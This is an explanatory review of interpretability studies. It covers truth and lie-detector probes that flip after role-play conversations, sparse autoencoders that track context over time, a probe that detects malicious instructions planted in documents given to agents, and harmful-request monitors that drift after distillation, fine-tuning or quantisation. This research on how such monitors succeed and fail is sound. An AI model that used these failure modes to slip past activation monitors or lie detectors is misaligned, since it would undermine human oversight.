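Rewording a question changes only a few words before the answer, but a conversation can add thousands, and the model's activations depend on all of them. The weights stay fixed throughout, so if a direction separates true answers from false ones at the start of a conversation but not at the end, only the text can have caused the change. Lampinen and colleagues, whose replayed conversation about machine consciousness was discussed earlier, tested this in detail.

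### Finding a direction for factuality

The researchers had a language model draft yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. They removed the ambiguous questions by hand. In the resulting sets, "yes" is right as often as "no", so a classifier can't succeed by detecting the word "yes". Some questions are generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others concern the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences).

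Gemma 3 27B read each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and the researchers recorded the residual stream at the answer. This shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it would never give. They then fitted a logistic regression to 90% of the generic questions and kept the rest for testing. The regression gives each answer a score φ, which is positive if the answer looks factual. To summarise a set of questions, they used a margin:

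margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question qᵢ and aᵢ⁻ is the non-factual one. Suppose there are only two questions, A and B:

| | A, factual | A, non-factual | B, factual | B, non-factual | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Every score falls by 3 | −1 | −5 | −2 | −4 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| The answers to A swap sides | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 + 1 = −2 |

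In the second row, a lie detector with its cut-off at zero would classify all four answers as non-factual, but the margin is unchanged because a shift shared by both answers cancels. The consciousness conversation produced such a shift, pushing all answers somewhat towards the non-factual end. In the third row, the margin is negative even though the two answers to B are still in the right order, so a negative margin means that the separation has reversed on balance, not necessarily for every question.

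The first context was a three-turn script in which the user declares "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The scripted model then gives two such answers, including that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. By the end of the script, non-factual answers to new science questions lay closer to the "factual" end than factual answers did. A direction fitted to ethics questions flipped in the same way. The model's own answers also flipped, and its accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

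One possible explanation is that the direction had always tracked the answer expected in context, which is normally the factual one, rather than factuality itself. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a more robust direction by adding opposite-day versions of the training questions, still labelled by what is true. A direction that tracked the expected answer would misclassify those examples. They used the new direction for the conversations described next.

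### What a conversation changes

The second conversation they replayed begins with the spiritual power of chakras and ends with the model describing itself as a god. As with the consciousness conversation, the margin for questions about the topic became negative, while generic questions roughly kept theirs. The accuracy of the model's own answers followed a similar pattern:

| Questions | No context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
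|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, where factuality could first be read reliably, and lasted through the later layers.

Gemma had not written its side of either conversation, so the effect might have come from reading words it would never produce. To check, the researchers sent Gemma the user's messages from the consciousness conversation and let it write its own replies, changing the messages slightly to fit. The margin for the topic questions flipped again.

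In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth as the model changed sides. The researchers also tested a late change of role in the chakras conversation by adding one exchange in which the user announces an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The topic margin moved much of the way back, though not above zero. The margin on generic questions unexpectedly fell too, even though the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

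Fiction had much less influence than the conversations did. After Gemma's context included a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, answers to questions about the sun hardly moved. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, with the same name as the model under test, had a somewhat larger effect. So text about a topic is not enough to produce the full effect.

Larger models changed more. The flip was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3, and the 4B version showed little reliable change, although it may just be worse at using a long context. Evidence from other model families is limited. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day flip, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance level even without a conversation (52.2%), so there was no baseline for measuring a change.

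### Steering can reverse its effect

The factuality scores come from activations at an answer already in the text, so they can't show whether the direction influences which answer the model gives. To test for a causal effect, Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token just before the answer, where it predicted whether the answer would be "Yes". Adding this direction to the activations made "Yes" more likely when there was no earlier context. After the chakras conversation, adding it made "No" more likely. After the consciousness conversation, it had much the same effect as with no context.

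A little calculus shows how this can happen. For a small push of size α along a direction v, the change in the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" is roughly

change ≈ α (g·v)

where g records how sensitive that preference is to each number in the residual stream. The researcher holds v fixed, but g depends on the rest of the context, because later layers combine the altered activation with everything else they read. If g turns far enough, g·v changes sign. A steering vector that works in one long conversation may therefore fail in another. The experiment doesn't establish what the factuality direction does, since it used a different direction at a different token.

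### Three explanations of the flip

The flipped margin has at least three possible explanations. The conversation may have changed what the model itself treats as true. The model may be playing a character, with the direction tracking what is true for that character while the model's own knowledge stays the same. Or the probe may have been measuring something that usually correlates with factuality all along, rather than factuality itself.

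Lampinen and colleagues favour role play as the explanation. The swings during the argument, the quick partial correction and the weak effect of stories all fit it well. But they also fit a probe that tracks whichever answer the model is likely to give, because a change of role changes the likely answer too. Training on opposite day should have guarded against this, yet the resulting directions behaved much like the original ones in both conversations, so protection against one prompt evidently doesn't guarantee protection against others.

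*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues for a version of the third explanation, in which such directions track how the model divides its probability among the possible answers. In experiments that separated the concept's labels from these probabilities, probing and steering worked as expected where the two agreed, but the effects weakened as the gap in probability shrank and reversed where labels and probabilities conflicted. On this account, a conversation that makes false answers more likely should flip a "factuality" probe.

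*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that many probes track the wrong thing. Three models, including Gemma 3 27B, answered questions as themselves and as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. If each answer stays with the prompt that produced it, a probe can score perfectly just by detecting the character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also put both the true answer and the character's answer after the same character prompt.

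They then looked for properties that the probes might be tracking instead of truth. In one test, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the model's reply is either "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, or "[11]", which is false but follows it. The table shows some results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each number is the chance that the probe ranks a true answer above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means the probe always ranks the false answer higher.

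| What the probe learned from | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the character's prompt | Truth against instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

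The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its perfect score in the final column is expected because they built its training data to separate truth from obedience. Its scores in the middle column are more informative, at least 0.900 in all three models with or without the shared prompt. So even while a model is playing a flat-earther, its activations contain a direction that ranks its normal answer above the character's. That counts against the view that adopting a character overwrites what the model treats as true.

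But von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions after a short character prompt, and they leave drift over long conversations to future work. Their training method resembles the opposite-day one, so it is unclear why one direction held and the other flipped. The difference may come from the length of the context, or from reading the activations at the end of the reply rather than at the word "Yes" or "No". They also expect to find more confounds. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all their tests for known confounds almost perfectly but still scored 0.171 under the character's prompt.

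*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) gives more support to role play. Sturgeon and colleagues prompted models to speak as historical figures, then compared false statements each figure would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that a luminiferous aether transmits light. After prompting, Llama 3.3 70B stayed in character on every identity question. Its truth probe scored the figure's false beliefs slightly higher than the other falsehoods, but still on the false side. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that their probe may also track coherence or likelihood.

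They therefore added two tests that need no probe. In one, the model has just asserted a false belief, and the user replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, the model answers a question whose answer depends on that belief. Even after fine-tuning on in-character answers, Llama defended the figure's false beliefs only 14.2% of the time and reasoned consistently from them 34.5% of the time. It often withdrew the claim while still speaking as the character. A model that had really adopted the beliefs should defend them and reason from them more often.

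Putting these methods together suggests how to separate the explanations:

| Explanation | A probe trained to ignore obedience and likelihood | The model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own assessment changed | Flips along with the original probe | Defends the claim and reasons from it, even outside the role |
| The model is playing a role | Still separates true from false | Gives up the claim when challenged or taken out of the role |
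| The original probe measured something else | Still separates true from false | No particular prediction; the original probe should also fail without any role, wherever truth conflicts with what it tracks |

The last two explanations can both be right, since a model may play a role while a poor probe follows the role's answers. The decisive experiment would apply a probe like von Klinski and colleagues' throughout the consciousness and chakras conversations, then challenge the model on what it had said. For now, the evidence from single questions favours role play and imperfect probes over a change in the model's assessment, but it doesn't establish what happens over a long conversation.

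### Why ordinary sparse autoencoders struggle with time

An SAE avoids the need to choose a property such as factuality, but a standard one encodes each token's activation without reference to the tokens before it. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that this amounts to an assumption about language. Minimising an SAE's loss is equivalent to finding the most probable features given the activations, if the probability of the features before seeing any data is

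P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ Πₜ exp(−λR(zₜ))

Here zₜ is the list of feature activations at token t, and R is the sparsity penalty. Because the expression is a product with one factor per token, it implies that the features at one token are independent of those at every other token. The factors all have the same form, so it also implies that about as many features are active at the thousandth token as at the tenth.

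Neither assumption fits real activations. In two language models, the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew steadily with position in the text, and the activations at the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance at the current one. That is far more than expected by chance. In a stream of 2,304 numbers, the width of Gemma-2-2B's, 500 random vectors would account for about 22% (500/2304) of another random vector.

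Claims about persistence can be wrong because a feature may stop firing late in a text even though the model still represents its content. If an SAE can use only 20 features per token and the activations come to need more, it will leave some out. Lubana and colleagues also prove that if this limit is too low, an SAE must sometimes assign different features to almost identical activations.

One study split the activations of stories into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part and compared each with the features. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, standard sparse autoencoders (SAEs) scored 0.35–0.37 with the slow part and 0.54 with the fast part. The study's alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, uses attention over earlier tokens to predict part of each activation and applies a sparse code only to the rest. The predicted part scored 0.75 with the slow part. It also grouped the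 tokens of a story by event, and in chat transcripts it was the only code that cleanly separated the user's words from the assistant's, which is the kind of information a researcher who suspects role play would want.

### Features with their own timescales

Temporal Feature Analysis decides in advance which part of the code will carry slow information. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, instead let training decide how long each feature lasts. They first checked that features in ordinary SAEs differ in this respect. Let pⱼ be the strength of the model's activation along feature j's decoder vector. The feature's persistence after τ tokens is

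Rⱼ(τ) = (average pⱼ τ tokens after j fires − overall average pⱼ) / (average pⱼ when j fires − overall average pⱼ)

If the overall average is 1, the average when the feature fires is 5, and the average 16 tokens later is 2, then Rⱼ(16) = (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25, which means a quarter of the rise remains.

Any run of grammatical sentences would show some persistence, so the researchers built a control by joining sentences from different documents. This keeps each sentence intact but removes the common topic. Persistence fell with distance τ roughly as τ to the power −0.32 in natural documents and about −0.9 in the shuffled ones. When the distance grows tenfold, about 48% of the signal remains in natural documents and 13% in shuffled ones. The lasting part of the signal therefore depends on the document as a whole. However, adding the previous token's feature activations removed less than 1%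 of an ordinary SAE's remaining reconstruction error.

A persistent SAE gives every feature a running state h alongside its activation a at the current token:

hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t−1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)

The decoder rebuilds the model's activation from h, and training sets a separate λⱼ between 0 and 0.999 for each feature (this λ is unrelated to the sparsity penalty). When λⱼ is near 0, the state follows the current token. When λⱼ is 0.9, half of the state remains after about seven tokens.

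Persistent SAEs rebuilt activations about as well as comparable standard SAEs, explaining 93% of the variance on Pythia-160M, against 94% for the standard SAE, and 73% on Gemma-2-2B, the same as the standard SAE. Most features were fast and responded to local patterns such as the phrase "U.S. Pat. No.", while the slowest 1% followed broad subjects such as cosmology or cancer research. In text spliced together from exam questions on five subjects, features chosen by their λ alone identified the current subject nearly as well as features chosen using the subject labels.

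Luo and colleagues also tested how long a signal lasts after its source. They had Gemma-2-2B read records of AI agents that had encountered a malicious instruction in a document but had not carried it out. They fitted a probe at the end of the document and tested, without refitting it, whether it could detect the instruction up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and ordinary SAEs gave the clearest signal at the start, but their accuracy fell towards chance with distance. The slow features gave a clearer signal farther from the document. Adding the slow features' directions to Gemma's activations also had the largest and most consistent effect on whether the model reported an attack.

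The model may not have retained the warning for 350 tokens, because the running state belongs to the SAE and could preserve a signal that the model's own activations had already lost. But the learned timescales suggest that carried-over state isn't the full explanation. One of the slow Gemma features that Luo and colleagues list, for cosmology, has λ = 0.918, so half its state is gone after eight tokens and only about a ten-trillionth remains after 350. Unless the features that detect attacks are much slower, they must have kept firing, which would mean that the model's activations still carried something relevant. Luo and colleagues think that both carried-over state and renewed firing contribute. Running the probe on a instead of h would help to separate them.

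A persistent SAE also keeps each feature's decoder vector fixed. It can measure how long activity along a direction lasts, but it can't detect when the direction's meaning changes, as seemed to happen with the factuality direction.

### When a probe fails to transfer

When a frozen probe stops working in a new context, the content may have moved to another direction, as it may when a probe fails on a retrained model. Researchers usually check this by fitting a new probe in the new context. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) did this with probes that detect when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. Probes fitted to single questions scored 0.20–0.55 (0.5 is chance) in longer conversations for three of the four models. New probes fitted to the conversations scored 0.925–0.935, and their directions lay 57–81 degrees from the subspace that the single-question probes had used.

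The new probes may have found the same content in a new place, or they may have learned something about how the conversations were written. A classifier that saw only the user's words, and no activations, did about as well as the new probes when it compared conversations at the same turn (0.79). A successful refit shows that some signal predicts the labels, but it may not be the signal the old probe used.

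Some probes keep their meaning during a conversation even when their scores drift. *Don't Ask* (2026) used probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models, and the scores drifted, mostly between the first and second turns. To test whether the probes still measured the same things, the experimenters told the models to adopt the high or low end of each state and looked only at turns 2–10. The probes scored the high end above the low end in all 32 combinations of model and state, and the difference was significant in 31. Repeating the original validity test later in the conversation is a direct way to check whether a drifting score has kept its meaning.

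Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, add a control that most transfer tests need. They used Gemma 2 2B to label abusive comments and adapted it without changing its weights, either by optimising the written instruction or by training extra vectors supplied alongside it. A probe fitted under the original instruction scored 0.77–0.83 under that instruction, but only 0.16–0.73 after adaptation. Refitting the probe brought its score back to 0.74–0.80. It would be easy to attribute the drop to what the model learned during adaptation.

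They then padded the original prompt to a matching length without optimising anything. The padding made the model worse at the task, degraded the probe's transfer in a similar way, and reproduced other supposed signs of adaptation. At an early layer, a single average shift accounted for 95% of the movement in the activations under padding, compared with 96–98% under the real adaptations. A failed transfer on its own doesn't show that a feature's meaning has changed, because extra text can be enough to break the probe.

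Two results in the conversation study weaken this objection. The generic questions kept their margin after the same long text, and the topic questions reversed rather than just becoming harder to classify. But the topic questions were harder from the start, with accuracies of 77.8% and 86.4% against 99.0% for general facts, so they may also be easier to disturb. A closer control would be to ask the consciousness questions after an equally long conversation about something else.

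## Reading a retrained model with probes and dictionaries fitted earlier

Further training changes a model's weights, so the same text can produce different activations. To test whether a feature survived, researchers can fit a probe or SAE to the original model, freeze it, and apply it to the retrained model. They must also freeze the averages and spreads used to scale the activations. They then fit a new probe or SAE to the retrained model, using the same examples, and compare it with the frozen one.

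| Frozen reader | Fresh reader | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The content still lies close enough to its old direction |
| Fails | Works | The content is still decodable, but in a different direction |
| Fails | Fails | This kind of reader can no longer recover the content at this layer |

### Probes that survived distillation

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether a probe that detects harmful requests in a base model still works on models later trained from it. The study used four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and each had two successors. One was the developer's chat model, trained to follow instructions. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, which here means fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model.

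Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words (for example, "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"). Each probe was a logistic regression on the residual stream at one layer, averaged over the prompt's last eight tokens. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups by type and tested on each group in turn after training on the other seven, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising a familiar type of prompt. The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one (0.5 is guessing).

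To measure how far the representation had moved, Tsatsos subtracted the average activation for safe prompts from the average for unsafe ones in each model. The table gives the angle between the resulting "safety direction" in the base model and the one in its successor.

| Base model | Successor | Angle | Frozen probe on base | Frozen probe on successor | Fresh probe on successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
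| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

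The direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the frozen probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, which the probes weren't trained on, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. For the distilled models, the uncertainty range includes a loss of 0.045 or somewhat more, so these results don't prove that the AUC was unaffected.

A fresh probe did better than the frozen probe in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. The successors separate safe from unsafe prompts slightly better than the base models do, and the frozen probe misses part of that improvement.

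A test like this also needs a model that has really changed. Tsatsos tried but excluded some models retrained only by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, so almost any probe would have transferred.

### How much accuracy should a rotation cost?

A turn of 30 degrees sounds large, but simple geometry predicts only a small loss. Suppose that the safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal spread, and let d′ be the distance between their centres divided by that spread. If their scores follow normal distributions, then

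AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe that points straight from one centre to the other gets the full d′. For a probe turned away by an angle θ, the centres appear only cos θ times as far apart, while the spread stays the same. The frozen probe should therefore keep a share cos θ of the separation.

For a fresh probe, an AUC of 0.92 corresponds to d′ = 1.99. Rotating the probe by 30 degrees leaves 87% of that separation (d′ = 1.72), and the AUC falls only to 0.89. The AUC would be 0.76 at 60 degrees and 0.5, or chance, at 90 degrees.

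Based on the measured angles, the frozen probe should keep a share of 0.82 to 0.86 in the distilled models, but the actual shares were 0.98, 0.88, 0.92 and 0.95. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lies in directions the probe doesn't read. A two-dimensional example shows how this could raise the share. The difference between the classes turns by 30 degrees, from (2, 0) to (2, 1.15), and a probe that reads the horizontal axis still gets 2. If the spread is the same in both directions, a fresh probe can also use the vertical part and gets 2.31, so the frozen probe keeps 87%, as predicted from the angle. If the prompts vary three times as much vertically, the vertical part barely helps even a fresh probe, and the frozen one keeps 98%.

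The evidence that real probes beat the prediction is weak because it comes from four models, each with wide uncertainty. The chat models were not consistently above or below the prediction.

The angle also depends on how the coordinates are scaled. Tsatsos divided every coordinate by its spread in the base model before comparing directions. Without this step, the cosine for Qwen2.5-Math-7B ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which group of prompts was left out, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated it.

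### What else could explain the transfer?

Distillation turned the safety direction by 30 to 35 degrees, which is roughly how far it turns directions in general, so the rotation does not show that distillation altered how the models represent harm in particular. Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than average. Distillation turned most of these by similar amounts, and it turned the direction for prompt length further than the safety direction in every model family.

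A probe might also transfer because it detects alarming words. Both models receive the same words, so such a probe is likely to work on both, whatever happened to their representation of harm. On XSTest, the best classifier given only the text had an AUC of 0.728, well below the 0.878–0.931 of the probes on the base models. On the second set, which contrasted toxic prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes 0.669–0.840, so for at least one model the transfer may have depended on little more than wording.

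A stable AUC doesn't guarantee a stable monitor either, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. At their default cut-off, the base models' probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled models.

### Probes that failed within 1,500 steps

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found much less stability. The accuracy of probes fitted partway through training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps, with all three seeds. The models appear to have been small transformers, with eight layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream, trained from scratch on artificial stories. Each probe had to identify a story detail, such as a character's name or the place.

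The information was still there. Dingeto ran both versions of the model on about 7,000 identical inputs and fitted an affine map, which is a matrix plus a constant, from the new activations to the old ones:

h_old ≈ A h_new + b

This step uses no labels. Applying the old probe to the mapped activations restored its original performance. Dingeto then restricted the map to find out how the activations had changed. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance. Nearly full recovery also required stretching or skewing the activations along 16 to 64 directions. Maps limited to one to four directions recovered almost nothing.

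It would be easy to read too much into a successful map. Dingeto's worked in nine cases out of nine, but six of those were pairs of models trained from different seeds, which had never shared any learned features. The map therefore shows that both models represent the same information in linearly related ways, not that a particular feature persisted. Mathematically, an old linear probe applied after an affine map is just another linear probe on the new activations:

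w·(A h_new + b) + c = (Aᵀw)·h_new + constant

Realignment is a way of finding a new probe without labels. It can't recover anything that the best fresh linear probe would miss.

Dingeto also describes a case where even newly fitted probes failed. Extra training objectives had made 64 chosen words unusually easy to detect in Pythia-160M, and newly fitted probes detected them with an AUC of 0.98–0.99. After 2,000 steps of ordinary training without those objectives, newly fitted probes reached only 0.79–0.81, close to the 0.77–0.79 for a model never trained with them. No affine map could have restored the old probes' performance, though a nonlinear probe might still have detected some of what they missed.

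### Why some probes last longer than others

Tsatsos used large models whose pretraining was complete, and tested a broad property that separates prompts into two classes. Dingeto used small models that were still learning, and the probes had to tell apart specific details. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes for four properties in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and tested them across 2,520 combinations of model, property, layer, seed and update. Some updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Others used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. QLoRA does the same to a quantised model.

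| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three kinds) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

How much accuracy a probe lost depended as much on the property it detected as on the update. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detected personal information in a text, and in 36% for probes that detected harmful requests. It fell that much in only 8% of cases for probes that separated unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. These last probes were trained on XSTest, the same prompts that Tsatsos used, so Tsatsos may have chosen an unusually durable property. The results also suggest that the amount of retraining isn't the main explanation for the damage, because LoRA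 damaged some probes more than distillation on 800,000 examples did, though it is presumably a lighter intervention.

Two of Duan's seven fine-tuning updates trained the models to rewrite texts containing personal information, which may partly explain why the probes for personal information did so badly. But safety training left the XSTest probes comparatively stable, so training a behaviour doesn't always disturb the probe for it. In a smaller check, probes that read the model's response lost more AUC than those that read the prompt (0.082 against 0.030). Tests on prompts alone may therefore underestimate how much retraining degrades probes.

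Most of the failures were again due to drift. In 42 combinations Duan checked, fresh probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. In a separate test, a map fitted without labels repaired all 111 stale probes, though a probe only had to regain half its lost performance or get back above 0.70 to count as repaired. The results for personal information are more persuasive. The best maps brought AUC to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Random maps, and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations, made the probes much worse.

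### Frozen dictionaries on chat models

Researchers can use a frozen SAE to test thousands of features at once. This also avoids much of the seed problem, because they don't have to train a second dictionary and match it to the first. According to Tsatsos, Kissane and colleagues tried this in 2024 with SAEs fitted to base models. They replaced a chat model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. On Mistral-7B, the base model's SAE preserved 98.85% of this ability, almost the same as the 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model. But on the first version of Gemma 2B, the base SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

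A dictionary fitted earlier can reconstruct a retrained model's activations well even if its features no longer fire on the same things. Galichin and colleagues (2026), also described by Tsatsos, tested pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. The base dictionaries reconstructed the chat models' activations only 7–8% worse. The base model's features stayed relevant but fired in different patterns, which they call feature drift. Of the five senses of "same", frozen decoder vectors guarantee the same direction, but the firing pattern has to be measured.

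### Following features through supervised fine-tuning

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, raw activations stayed nearly unchanged while SAE features became much less similar, and this gap grew steadily with training and with depth. When Gemma 3 1B was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, feature similarity at layer 22 fell to 0.740 after 400 examples and to its low of 0.557 after 2,000. At layer 7 it was still 0.874. Training on just 50 examples of tool use lowered feature similarity at layer 22 to 0.873.

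Raw similarity can hide a real change. If an activation is (10, 1) and fine-tuning turns it into (10, −1), its cosine similarity with the original is 0.98, because the large shared number dominates. If the second number carried the content, that content has reversed. But an SAE can also exaggerate a change, since a tiny change in an activation close to a feature's threshold can switch the feature on or off. A useful control would be to add random noise that lowers the raw similarity by the same amount as fine-tuning did, and measure how far the feature similarity falls.

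The study also looked for the features that fine-tuning disturbed most. It took the main directions in which the activations had moved, pushed the original activations along them, and recorded which features switched on or off. The analysis kept ten features for each direction that stood out, so the counts measure the number of these directions, not how many features changed. Safety training yielded 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22 because three directions stood out at layer 7 and one at layer 22. These counts are therefore weak evidence that safety training affected early layers more than late ones. The finding that mathematics training disturbed features for computer code is similarly weak, because it comes from 20 features at layer 22, five of which concerned code.

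### Quantisation can damage features without hurting predictions

Quantisation doesn't teach a model anything new, so it is a cleaner test of a frozen dictionary. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) applies the same SAE to the original and quantised models on identical tokens, then correlates each feature's activations in the two models. A feature counts as surviving if the correlation is above 0.9, degraded if it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it is below 0.5. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a negative change is an improvement.

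| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

The seven-bit version predicted text slightly better than the original model, but nearly a fifth of its active features had degraded. On a second perplexity measure, which gives the model more context, even the six-bit version did better than the original. Ordinary performance tests can therefore miss changes that matter to someone using the old dictionary. The correlation can also miss changes, since a feature that fires on all the same tokens at half strength would still score a perfect 1.

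These losses seem to conflict with the finding that quantisation hardly affects probes. One reason is that the probe study mostly used more careful quantisation methods, while the feature study simply rounded each weight to the nearest available value. Another is that a probe can combine evidence from the whole activation and only has to rank two classes of prompt correctly, whereas a feature has to reproduce its activation token by token.

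Features that fired strongly were the most likely to survive. At six bits, 92% of the Gemma features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5% of those in the bottom quarter. Duan also pruned the models until their perplexity was close to that of the six-bit versions. Pruning damaged largely the same features as quantisation, and damage per feature correlated at 0.98 between the two methods. Because the dictionary stayed fixed, this is better evidence about individual features than the pruning study by Borobia and colleagues, which had to match features across newly trained SAEs.

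### Features that the dictionary never had

A frozen dictionary has no entry for something the model learned later. Part of the new content will end up in the reconstruction error, and the rest can appear as activity in old features that overlap with it. An SAE for Gemma 3 1B may have 16,384 features in a stream of 1,152 numbers, so some combination of old features can usually approximate a new direction. A researcher may then conclude that familiar features changed when the model has gained a new one. An increase in reconstruction error is a warning sign, but the model may have gained a feature even if the error doesn't increase.

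Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, reduce the problem by fitting the dictionary after the model's training is over. They pool activations from the base model and all its later checkpoints, train one SAE on the mixture, and then freeze it. Every feature has the same decoder vector at every checkpoint, and the dictionary can include features that appear only late in training. However, if the direction representing some content changes gradually, the SAE may give that content two features. One would fade while the other grew, as though the model had replaced one feature with another.

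They applied the method to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct while it learned mathematics by reinforcement learning. At each checkpoint, they averaged each feature's activation at the last token of the same prompts. A feature's drift is its average at the final checkpoint minus its average at checkpoint 0. Drift was small and gradual, and most of it occurred in about ten features. The largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, which is close to the output.

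The features that grew responded mainly to arithmetic symbols, mathematical formatting and the starts of new steps, while features for the people, objects and units in a problem weakened. When Du and colleagues added the strengthened directions to the base model, the share of correct answers in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the fully trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy changed much less when they ignored the format. This fits their view that the early training mostly taught the model to present answers it could already find. Longer training improved the reasoning somewhat, and accuracy with the format ignored rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

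### When the retrained model writes different text

Du and colleagues measured drift on fixed prompts. Many studies instead record activations while each model writes its own answers, which can produce apparent drift even if the representation of each text is unchanged. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on answers with numbered steps and 0 on other answers. If a model uses numbered steps in half its answers, the feature's average activation is 1. If training raises that share to 80%, the average becomes 1.6, although the feature responds to each answer as before.

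Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, separate the two kinds of change with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

T is the average activation of a feature. For a given answer, s is the feature's activation before training, Δs is how much that activation changes when the retrained model reads the same answer, and ω is the answer's probability after training divided by its probability before. The covariance and the average E are taken over the original model's answers. The first term, selection, measures the change in T from writing different answers, and the second, transmission, measures the change from representing the same answers differently.

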